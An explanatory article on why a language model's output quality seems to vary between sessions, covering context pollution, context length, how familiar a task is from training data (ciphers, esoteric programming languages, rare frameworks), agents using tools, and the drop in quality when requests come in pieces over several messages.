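# Why the same AI model seems better in one session and worse in another

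## What can differ between two uses of the same model?

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and continues it. People who use one every day often notice that the quality of its work varies, sometimes within an afternoon, although the model's name on the screen stays the same. One version of this complaint is especially common among programmers. A coding assistant's fix for a bug fails, the programmer pastes in the error message, and the assistant offers a similar fix that fails in the same way. After an hour of this, the programmer opens a new chat, describes the bug again and gets a working fix on the first attempt.

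Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, treats this as routine. *Best practices*, its guide to the coding assistant Claude Code, lists the pattern as "Correcting over and over" and advises clearing the conversation after two failed corrections and writing a better opening request. The old conversation may well have been the trouble, but a restart changes several things at once. Knowing how a chat model runs helps to identify them.

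### How a chat model runs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "the cat sat on the", to take an example from the programmer Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work*, "mat" is almost certain. The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. If x is the text so far and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

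p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a mistake in the first line of an answer becomes part of the input for every line that follows.

The weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that turn the input into probabilities. Training sets them, and they stay fixed once the provider releases the model. Chatting with the model does not change them, even if the user corrects it many times.

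So the model retains nothing from one call to the next, which Willison calls being "stateless". The software around the model produces the conversation on the screen by storing the messages and sending all of them back with every new one. In Willison's example, a user asks for a Python function that downloads a file, gets one, and then asks for a version that uses a different library "instead". The second call contains the first request, the first answer and the new request, laid out like a script in which the assistant speaks next. Without the earlier messages, it would be unclear what "instead" refers to.

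Developers see this more clearly than chat users do, because they do the sending. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer must by default supply the full history with each request, and the assistant's earlier messages need not have come from Claude at all: the developer can write them. The model gets a transcript, with no separate record of which lines it produced. An experiment by Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, threw up a nice illustration. They had swapped the assistant's side of some conversations for random filler, and in one of them OpenAI's GPT-5.2 apologised for its "earlier replies", which it described as "unrelated garbage text". It had written none of them. (Anthropic is also testing a feature in which its own servers keep the conversation for a few minutes and the developer sends only what is new. That changes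 who stores the text. The model still works from it.)

A model's context is everything it reads before it answers, which is usually much more than the visible messages. It usually starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the provider or developer that the user does not see. In a coding tool, these can run to hundreds of lines. The context may also include files, stored memories from other conversations and, when the model works as an agent, the results of the tools it has called. The context window is the limit on how many tokens the model can take in. By mid-2025, that limit had reached a million tokens for Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (Drew Breunig, *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, 2025). Anthropic warns that a single debugging session with an agent can consume tens of thousands of tokens.

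The software that assembles all this is the harness. It inserts the system prompt, runs the tools and trims the history when the window fills up. Claude Code replaces a long conversation with a summary as the limit approaches. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a more elaborate harness, built by the independent developer Joel Zhang, that let Gemini 2.5 Pro play the video game Pokémon Blue. Every 25 turns, a second instance of the model looked over the same context and criticised the play. The harness replaced the record of moves with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns. Late in the game, the model's record of its early moves was largely a summary of summaries, and a mistake in one of them could remain after the original record was gone.

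Leaving old text unchanged also saves money. Providers charge less for input that begins the same way as a recent request, because their servers can reuse the earlier calculation. Willison points out that coding agents avoid editing the earlier conversation to keep that discount, so a bad guess made early in a session tends to stay in the conversation. Starting a new chat doesn't always clear everything either. Claude Code loads a file of standing instructions, CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session, so restarting won't remove a wrong assumption in that file.

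Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and the amount can also vary while the text they are given stays the same. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model produces 32 tokens to arrive at a visible answer of one letter, C. A reasoning effort setting controls how much reasoning the model writes, and many coding tools let the user turn it up or down.

The other difference is chance. The software normally picks each token at random, favouring likelier ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. Identical inputs can therefore give different answers. Google's testers gave the older Gemini 1.5 Pro the same 46-minute video three times and asked what colour of T-shirt some robot arms were trying to fold. Its answers were teal or turquoise, then orange, then dark blue. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered blue all three times, but it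 placed the scene at 27:29, 27:26 and 27:28, and only the first was exact. Three trials are far too few to measure a rate, but they show that someone who asked once and got "orange" would have come away with a lower opinion of the model than someone who asked the same question about the same video and got "dark blue".

### One expression and five explanations

A single expression holds all the pieces. Write the chance that an answer is good as

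p(correct | task, context, weights, service settings)

where the bar means "given". The task is what the user wants done, and it fixes what would count as correct. The context is the text from which the model has to work that out. These need separate terms because the same task can come at the start of a chat or after fifty messages, and because a user can describe it well or badly. The weights are the trained numbers, the same for everyone on the same version of the model. The service settings take in the remaining machinery: reasoning effort, the rule for drawing tokens, the serving software and the hardware under it. The harness has no term of its own, since it acts mostly by deciding what goes into the context.

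Nobody can directly observe p, the probability of a good answer. A user sees only individual answers, each of which is one random draw. Suppose p stays at 0.7 and someone makes ten unrelated requests a day. About one day in seven will bring nine or ten good answers, and about one day in twenty-one will bring four or fewer. The user could easily conclude that the model was better on some days than others, even though p never changed.

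Five explanations compete for such a story when it is about a real model:

- Task familiarity: Tuesday's task resembles the model's training data less closely than Monday's did, so the same weights handle it less well.
- Context pollution: errors, wrong assumptions or superseded material in the context are damaging the later answers.
- Length effect: the context has grown so large that the sheer amount of text lowers quality, whatever the text contains.
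- Service change: the provider has altered the model, its settings, its software or its hardware, with or without an announcement.
- Chance or expectation: p is the same on both days, and the user either had an unlucky run of draws or judged similar answers more harshly.

Task familiarity does not fit neatly into the expression because it depends on both the task and the model's weights. The user's expectations do not appear in the expression because they affect how the user judges an answer once the model has produced it.

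The programmer's better result in the new chat has several possible explanations. Opening a new chat removed both the failed fixes and thousands of tokens, so pollution and length are both possible causes. The programmer probably also described the bug better the second time, having learned something from an hour of failure. The new chat also drew a new sample, and the service could in principle have changed over the hour. Task familiarity is the least likely explanation because the bug was the same in both chats, though a fresh description can make an odd problem look more like a common one. Telling these explanations apart requires changing one factor while holding the others constant.

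Huang and colleagues describe a coding case in which a user asked for code to plot data with a method called UMAP, then later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. GPT-5.2 still had its UMAP code in the context and copied a distance setting from it into the new code, where the researchers say it does not work. When the assistant's earlier messages were removed and the user's were kept, the same model wrote t-SNE code without that setting. A second model, acting as judge, scored the first answer 3 out of 10 and the second 8. The task and weights were the same both times, and the error recognisably came from the earlier answer, so context pollution is by far the most likely explanation. However, the case compares only one answer from each condition, and the researchers chose it as an illustration.

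The explanations can also work together. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants a special item, TEA, which the original game does not contain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing the original, decided at several points that it needed the TEA and spent many hours looking for it. This false belief seems to have come from training text about the remakes. The context probably helped to sustain it, because the harness kept the model's goals and summaries there, and *Gemini 2.5* describes how misinformation in those places could take a very long time to undo. For a second run, the model had instructions to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew of the game. Several such false beliefs did not come back, although Google's team suspects that the instruction also kept the model from using some useful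 knowledge.

### Where "context rot" and "poisoned context" come from

The term "context rot" is recent and covers two of the effects described above, context pollution and the length effect. On 18 June 2025, Workaccount2, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, wrote of language models that "they poison their own context" and suggested the term for the result. Willison (2025) reposted the comment the same day and credited it with coining the term. In the commenter's experience, quality falls fastest when the context fills up with distractions and dead ends, but with Gemini 2.5 it began to fall at around 100,000 tokens even when the context was good. The commenter's workaround was to have the old session summarised and start a new one from the summary.

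Programmers were already talking about "poisoned" chats that spring, and Google's report used "context poisoning" for the Pokémon fixations at about the same time. On 22 June, Breunig took the phrase from that report and defined it as an error that gets into the context and that the model then repeatedly refers to. He listed three other failures alongside it: distraction, where a very long context crowds out what the model learned in training; confusion, where unnecessary material leads to a poor answer; and clash, where parts of the context contradict each other. A week later Willison (2025), in *How to Fix Your Context*, presented all four as patterns of context rot, which made "context rot" an umbrella term.

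In July the database company Chroma published *Context Rot*, a study of 18 models that used the phrase for the effect of input length. Many people now know the phrase in that narrower sense, and some credit Chroma with inventing it. *P6* (2025), a set of course notes from September, attributes the phrase to Chroma researcher Kelly Hong, but it appeared earlier in the forum comment.

Manuals for coding tools now routinely cover "poisoning", but they define it more loosely than Breunig did. Roo Code's *Context Poisoning* includes irrelevant data as well as false data, lists outdated code comments and pasted logs among the causes, and advises users to treat an affected session as disposable. IBM's *Context poisoning*, written for the company's assistant Bob, links the problem to statelessness, because the software resends the bad data with every prompt until the user resets or condenses the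 conversation. A single bad answer would otherwise matter little.

Huang and colleagues prefer "context pollution", a term they credit to Anthropic, for errors, fabrications and habits of style that carry over from a model's earlier answers into later ones. An outdated file or a withdrawn instruction can cause the same trouble, so it makes sense to use the term for those too. "Pollution" also has the advantage of not implying intent. Context pollution is accidental, and deliberate attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone plants hostile instructions in material the model will read, are a separate subject.

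## How much does quality depend on whether a task resembles the training data?

Two requests that look equally hard to the user can differ greatly in difficulty for the model, because one resembles thousands of passages in its training data and the other resembles almost none. This difference can explain why a week of work on ordinary web pages went well and a week of less common tasks did not, but it can't explain why the same request goes well on Monday and badly on Tuesday.

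### Why a common answer is easier than a rare one

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token in a passage from the text before it. The training software checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. The passages come mostly from the public internet, so the model gets far more practice with things people write about often. It also learns how likely any stretch of text is in general, which can interfere with tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant.

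McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, worked this out using shift ciphers, in which the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The best known is rot-13, with a shift of 13, which people use on forums to hide spoilers. A coded message has exactly one right decoding, and a simple rule finds it. By Bayes' rule, though, the probability of an answer given a request is proportional to two things multiplied together:

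P(answer | request) ∝ P(request | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well the answer fits the coded message. The second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the request. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every answer but the right one, so the second factor doesn't affect the result. But a trained model has learned the cipher only approximately, so several answers fit to some degree, and the second factor helps determine which one the model gives.

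As a hypothetical example, suppose the right answer fits the coded message 20 times better than a certain wrong answer does. If both answers are equally likely as English, the right one is favored 20 to 1. If the wrong one is 100 times likelier as English, the wrong one is favored 5 to 1, even though neither the cipher nor the model's knowledge of it has changed. McCoy and colleagues argue that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it did this calculation, not that it carries out the calculation internally.

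The researchers tested this idea on 100 real sentences from the news site Global Voices. They made a less likely version of each by having another model swap in unexpected words, then shuffled the result to make a very unlikely version, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded 51% of the likely sentences from rot-13 but only 13% of the very unlikely ones. The instruction and the rule stayed the same, and the temperature was zero, so random sampling had little effect on the results. Some of the wrong answers were fluent English. In a test that shifted letters by 12 places instead of 13, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

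Resemblance to the training data also affects ordinary tasks such as counting. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). People write "30" much more often than "29". Gemini's long search for the TEA in Pokémon Blue looks like a related mistake.

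Lack of practice can lower a model's accuracy even when a rare task is no more complicated than a similar common one. GPT-4 translated sentences into the most common variety of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy and into a rare variety with 23%. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

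GPT-4 is now several generations old, and McCoy and colleagues mostly asked it to answer without reasoning first. They repeated part of the work on o1, a 2024 model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). o1 still did better when the correct answer was a likely one. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. But the gap between common and rare versions of a task almost disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%.

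Scores that close to the ceiling can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order much more reliably than into reverse alphabetical order. When the sentences were less likely, it was less accurate on the rare cipher shift of 12 than on the common shift of 13. o1 also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare cipher and the rare kind of acronym than on the common ones, even where accuracy was nearly identical and a user would have noticed only a longer wait. Rare and common versions of the other three tasks took about the same number of tokens. A low reasoning effort setting that cuts this reasoning short would presumably reduce accuracy on the rarer tasks first, though the researchers didn't test that.

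### Measuring familiarity when the training data are secret

All of this requires some measure of how common a task is in the training data, which the companies behind the leading models don't publish. Researchers therefore count examples in public data and hope that it is similar. McCoy and colleagues searched C4, a large public collection of web text, for phrases that people use to mention a task, such as "rot-13" or "Caesar cipher". They had to check the results by hand because some terms have other meanings. ROT2, for instance, is also the name of a gene. They also tried searching for coded words, but "stop" with each letter moved back by one becomes "rsno", which matched mentions of the Royal Scottish National Orchestra.

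The counts are crude, but they were consistent with how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sorted lists. "In alphabetical order" appeared about 150 times as often as "in reverse alphabetical order", and both models were better at sorting alphabetically. For numbers, "in descending order" appeared only about 1.5 times as often as "in ascending order", and neither model did significantly better in one direction. The result for numbers is some evidence that the models' trouble with reverse alphabetical order wasn't simply due to sorting backwards being harder.

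Researchers usually estimate how common a programming language is by counting projects or files. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) counted projects on the code-sharing site GitHub by the language their owners had tagged. They found 684,596 for Python and 2,028 for Brainfuck, a language invented to be as small as possible, a ratio of about 340 to 1. A follow-up paper, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), counted files in an open collection of code and got a ratio of roughly 100,000 to 1. Both counts show that Brainfuck is very rare, but their ratios differ by a factor of about 300. Such figures can support a claim that one language is much less common than another, but not a precise scale.

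Public counts also exclude the later stages of training, which use material that companies select or create themselves. Sharma and Chopra assume that no company would pay to train a model on languages with no commercial use. That seems likely, but outsiders can't verify it.

### The same 80 problems in familiar and strange languages

People design esoteric programming languages as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck, for example, has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their values by one at a time. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer reads in any of four directions. Whitespace ignores every character except spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has no variables and builds everything, including numbers, out of functions. A Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play. All five languages can in principle compute anything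 Python can.

Sharma and Chopra used that fact to separate the effect of the problem from the effect of the language. They wrote 80 programming problems in four levels of difficulty, from adding two integers to textbook algorithms, and asked five models to solve them in each language. The prompt included the language's documentation. A solution counted only if its output was exactly right on all six tests.

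In Python and JavaScript, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 79. In the five esoteric languages, scores ranged from 0 to 11%. GPT-5.4 got the highest score, nine out of 80, in Befunge-98 when it could see its test results and revise its program up to five times. No model solved a problem above the easiest level in these languages, and none solved any problems in Whitespace.

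Showing the models three worked examples hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Their results table implies an even smaller gain, with 26 problems solved without examples and 31 with them, out of 2,000 attempts each. They contrast this with earlier work by Wang and colleagues, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a terse language derived from Python. Perhaps examples help most when they show how an unfamiliar task resembles something the model already knows.

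Bad luck does not explain the low scores either. Even with eight attempts at each problem, GPT-5.4 solved only 8.8% of the Befunge-98 problems, compared with 5% on a single attempt. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the models' errors were mostly valid programs that did the wrong thing, but in the other three languages, most of GPT-5.4's programs failed before they could start. GPT-5.4 began one Whitespace program with an introduction in English, even though it had been told to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks.

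The drop from 100% to 11% can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone, because these languages are hard by design as well as rare. An experienced programmer would also take far longer to add two numbers in Brainfuck than in Python. Sharma and Chopra call the exotic syntax the more important of the two causes when they describe how they designed the test.

In an appendix, they nonetheless argue that the low scores are due mostly to scarce training data. They point out that models have solved olympiad mathematics problems and found new algorithms, so difficulty alone does not push scores down to single digits. Models also do well in Rust, which is less common than Python but still mainstream. And when other researchers made a mathematical task steadily more complex, accuracy fell gradually instead of collapsing.

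The mathematics shows that models can handle hard problems, which the Python scores had already established, but the objection is that the notation is hard. Rust is a better comparison, but its designers wanted people to be able to use it. Performance also doesn't consistently rise with the number of tagged projects. Whitespace has more than Befunge-98, 125 against 86, yet the models handled Befunge-98 best and could not write Whitespace at all. Sharma and Chopra concede that proving the case would take an invented language, so that its difficulty could be held fixed while the amount of it in the training data varied. The safest conclusion is that the 11% figure reflects both the languages' rarity and their awkwardness.

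### Rare languages that people actually use

Erlang and Racket are better for separating the effect of a language's rarity from that of its difficulty, because both are much rarer than Python but were designed for practical use. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 LeetCode programming problems in nine languages, submitting each first answer to the site's automatic judge. The strongest model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 79.8% of the problems in Python, 71.2% in Rust, 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket.

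Differences in popularity seem to matter most among the least popular programming languages. Gu and colleagues counted GitHub projects with many stars and found that C++ has less than half as many as Python, Rust about a fifth as many, and Erlang about 1/150 as many. DeepSeek-V3 scored one point lower in C++ than in Python, nearly nine points lower in Rust, and 55 points lower in Erlang.

The loss also grew with the difficulty of the problem. DeepSeek-V3 solved 89% of easy problems in Python and 49% in Erlang, but only 59% of hard problems in Python and 5% in Erlang. This is consistent with what McCoy and colleagues found when they gave o1 harder versions of their tasks. A model may handle an unfamiliar language or a difficult problem but fail when a task combines the two, so a user could get very mixed impressions of how good it is at Erlang.

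Some of the scores look suspiciously low. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 63% of the problems in Python but none of the 3,011 in Erlang, where nearly all its programs failed to compile. Gu and colleagues used a script to strip comments and explanations from every answer before submission, and a fault in that script could also produce programs that do not compile. But DeepSeek-V3 solved 732 Erlang problems through the same process, so it worked at least some of the time. The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, also had only one attempt at each problem and could not run their code and fix it.

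### What changes when the model has tools

In their June 2026 study, Sharma and colleagues gave the same 80 problems to six coding agents that could edit files and run programs. They used four of the esoteric languages and left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through the problems in one long session and could test its programs as often as it liked. It had three chances per problem to submit a program to hidden tests, and it saw only how many tests passed.

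The table gives the percentage of problems each agent solved. For comparison, the second column gives each agent's score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test that uses real bug reports from popular Python projects.

| Agent | SWE-Bench Verified | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average of the four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
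| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The six agents score within seven points of each other on familiar work but are 88 points apart on unfamiliar work. Someone who used Opus and Haiku only for routine Python could reasonably think them nearly equal until they tried an unfamiliar task. Luck doesn't explain the differences, because Sharma and colleagues ran every combination of agent and language three times, and the totals never varied by more than two problems out of 80.

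GPT-5.4 is the most informative case because both studies tested it at its highest reasoning setting. It solved at most five Brainfuck problems in the first study and 79 in the second, and its Whitespace score rose from zero to 80. No model had solved any Whitespace problems in the first study, but in the second it was the easiest of the four languages, and even Haiku solved most of the problems. The zeros in the first study therefore largely reflected the difficulty of typing invisible characters, which a short script can do easily. They are much weaker evidence that the models couldn't work out what a Whitespace program should do.

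The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it by hand. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and nothing in the agents' instructions suggested it. Opus first did this on the fourth problem, which was to add two integers. It started by writing 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a small Python library and used it to generate a 24,500-character program, which passed.

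The library keeps track of details that a Brainfuck programmer would otherwise have to remember. Brainfuck has no named variables, so a programmer who stores a minus sign in, say, the ninth cell has to remember where it is and count the steps there and back. Opus's library gives the cell a name, and Python calculates the steps. Other functions copy a value, check whether two values are equal or handle a number one decimal digit at a time. When a test fails, the agent corrects the Python and generates the whole program again. Opus kept using the library, so its work on the fourth problem helped with many later ones.

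Sharma and colleagues then forbade such generators. Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Scores also dropped sharply in Befunge-98. The researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' command line, so losing its other uses may have contributed to the drops. When they allowed generators but required JavaScript or Rust instead of Python, GPT-5.4 did about as well as it had with Python, while Opus solved 63 problems with JavaScript and 55 with Rust. The agents needed a language they knew well, but not necessarily Python.

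Another experiment tested whether the weaker agents just hadn't thought of the trick. In some runs, the agent received written advice drawn from Opus's successful session, which was to treat Python as a compiler, build reusable parts and test them on awkward inputs. In others, it also received a small library of working code that contained no solved problems. In Brainfuck, the advice alone left Sonnet at 12 solved problems, while adding the library raised it to 64, the same as Opus. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library. Haiku went from 4 to 3 with the advice and to 7 with the library.

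So the middling agents could use the library but could not build it, and Haiku could do neither. The results in Befunge-98 were similar, with GPT-5.4 mini rising from 11 to 64 with the library. They are harder to interpret, because the library there was a small simulator for trying out programs, and the agents could already run Befunge-98 without it. Allowing more test runs had a similar effect to giving advice. Opus improved as the limit rose, while Haiku stayed near the bottom even with no limit.

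Tools can therefore make up for much of a model's unfamiliarity with a task, provided that the model is strong enough to use them. They let the model apply what it already knows, as when an agent that can't write Brainfuck relies on its knowledge of Python. McCoy and colleagues had suggested a similar remedy for o1's trouble with unlikely answers, which was to hand some of the work to ordinary code that involves no guessing. Using tools this way also requires a reliable way to detect wrong answers, such as an interpreter for a Brainfuck program. Nothing comparable exists for a contract in an unusual area of law.

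### Everyday software

For a second experiment, Gu and colleagues had coding assistants build 17 everyday applications, such as a cinema ticket service and a library catalogue, each with six different sets of web frameworks. (A framework is ready-made code on which programmers build an application.) The assistants were Cursor and CodeBuddy, both running Claude Sonnet 4, and GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5. The experimenter wrote no code and gave no advice, only pasting error messages back into the chat until the application worked or the attempts ran out.

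With established tools such as Django, or React with Express, the assistants completed most of the applications, often within three attempts. With Svelte and FastAPI, or SolidJS and Actix Web, many applications took more than five attempts or never worked. In a further set of tasks, which included chatbots and data stores, those using popular tools typically needed one or two rounds of correction, while those using niche tools often needed five to ten.

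FastAPI is not obscure, though. In Gu and colleagues' figures, it has more GitHub stars than Django, while Django has several times as many questions on the programmers' site Stack Overflow. Django dates from 2005 and FastAPI from 2018, so people have had much longer to post tutorials, questions and code about Django. A model's training data probably reflects that accumulated text more than programmers' current preferences. If so, a programmer who switches to a newer tool, or to a newer version of an old one, may find the assistant worse at it for a while.

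Unfamiliarity may not explain all the extra attempts either. An unfamiliar framework may cause the first failure, but the broken code then stays in the context and may help cause the next one. By the fifth attempt, the context holds four broken versions of the application.

Models should have the same problem, to a greater degree, with private code. Sharma and colleagues chose esoteric languages partly as a stand-in for companies' internal languages, configuration files and home-made interfaces, which rarely or never appear in public code. The stand-in is imperfect because a company's internal tools are usually less strange than Befunge-98 but often worse documented.

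### Unfamiliar tasks can become easy

Sharma and colleagues compare their work to ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) released *ARC-AGI-3* in March, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79%, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% that month, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

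Newer models may have become better at learning rules as they go, or their developers may have trained them on similar games once the test was public, which would have made the games more familiar. The scores alone don't show which. Either way, this kind of task went from nearly impossible to solved in only eight months, so a user's sense of what models can't do may be out of date by the next release.

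GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score came from a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%.

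## Why do models do worse when a request unfolds over several messages?

A user can describe a task fully in one message or start with a sentence and add details after each reply. The model ends up with the same information either way, but in the second case the context also contains answers it wrote before it had all the facts. Someone who worked the first way on Monday and the second way on Tuesday could see quality fall even though the task, the weights and the service had stayed the same. The programmer who gives up on a long chat and describes the bug again in a new one is switching from the second way to the first.

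### Cutting up a request

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the difference by splitting tasks from standard tests into pieces. One maths problem asks how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. The researchers turned this into five short messages. The first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the others mention his sister, his speed, his target and the melting. A model that answers once it knows the speed and the target will say three hours if it hasn't yet been told about the melting.

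To prepare the requests, the researchers had GPT-4o split each one into separate facts, and they dropped any request that produced fewer than three. GPT-4o then reworded the facts as chatty messages that would make sense in any order, as long as the overall aim came first. To check that no information had been lost, the researchers ran the original request, the joined messages and the joined messages in shuffled order ten times each. They kept a request only if both joined versions achieved at least 80% of the original's score. Finally, they reviewed and edited the messages by hand.

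A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It could see all the pieces of the request and the conversation so far, and it revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fitted best. For example, if the tested model asked how fast Jay worked, GPT-4o-mini could reply with his speed. The tested model was not warned that the request was incomplete. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, and only its best answer counted. That rule favours the multi-message conversations, because a model that gets everything in one message has only one attempt.

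Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on 600 requests across six tasks. Each model got each request ten times in each of three forms: the original, the pieces spread over several messages, and the pieces joined into a bulleted list in one message. This came to more than 200,000 conversations. The results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, are fairly typical:

| Task | Original request | Pieces joined in one message | Pieces over several messages |
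|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Elementary maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower on average when the request came in pieces. When the pieces were joined into one message, models scored 95.1% as well as they did on the original request, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The length effect is also an unlikely explanation, because the total context was below 20,000 tokens for every task and usually below 8,000, according to the conference version of the paper (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026). Reasoning before answering did not help much. The two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

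Splitting a task across messages does not always worsen performance. In a side experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated German documents that arrived two sentences at a time, and they scored about as well as when they got the whole document at once. A new sentence rarely changes the right translation of an earlier one, so the model can add to its previous work. In the snowball problem, by contrast, the detail that snowballs melt makes the previous answer wrong.

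### Aptitude and unreliability

An average score can fall because a model has lost the ability to do a task or because it now succeeds only some of the time. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues looked at the spread of scores when a model attempted the same request repeatedly. If S is the set of scores from those attempts, on a scale from 0 to 100, then

aptitude A = 90th percentile of S

unreliability U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

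Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Suppose a model writes a table caption ten times from a complete request and scores 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95 and 95. Its average is 88, its aptitude is 95 and its unreliability is 95 − 80 = 15. When the same request comes in pieces, it scores 20, 20, 35, 40, 55, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 90. Its average drops to 56 and its unreliability rises to 70, but its aptitude only falls to 90.

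In the real results, splitting a request across several messages lowered aptitude by about 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Good and bad runs of a typical split request were about 50 points apart. Stronger models were more reliable than weaker ones when the request came in a single message, but that advantage largely disappeared in the longer conversations.

Four of the six tasks have answers that are simply right or wrong, so every score on them is 0 or 100. On these tasks, a model that gets a request right anywhere from two to eight times out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If its chance of success fell from 100% to 60% on every request, its aptitude would not change. The small drop in aptitude therefore mainly means that the models could still solve most of the requests sometimes. Luck matters most to a user when the success rate is near 50%,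 because the same conversation could easily go well one day and badly the next.

Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, doesn't solve the problem. Setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when requests were complete. When requests came in pieces, unreliability stayed around 30, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. A model can still give different replies to the same input at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation, including what the user says next.

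Laban and colleagues also cut 31 requests into two to eight pieces. They concluded that the number of pieces made little difference once there was more than one. But GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 with one piece to 49 with two and 71 with eight, so the number seems to have mattered for that model. The researchers chose unusually complicated requests for this test, which may exaggerate the harm from a single follow-up message.

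### Answering before the facts are in

The researchers attribute much of the drop in performance to models answering too soon. They could compare early and late answers only in the Python and maths tasks, because in the other four the models nearly always attempted an answer after the first message. The average score was 30.9 when the first complete answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.

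Laban and colleagues suggest that models guess at the missing details in their early answers, then fail to drop those guesses when the real details arrive. Consistent with this, each new attempt tended to be longer than the last, and even the correct Python functions averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 when the model had the complete request from the start. The extra code could be left over from wrong guesses that the model patched instead of removing.

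Long replies also seem to make models do worse. Among conversations in which the same model handled the same request, those with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, against 35.6 for those with the longest. A long reply has room for more assumptions than a short one, which may only ask a question. The models also made less use of material from the middle of a conversation. When they summarized documents that arrived in batches, 20% of the citations after the eighth message were to the newest batch and only 8% each to the second and third.

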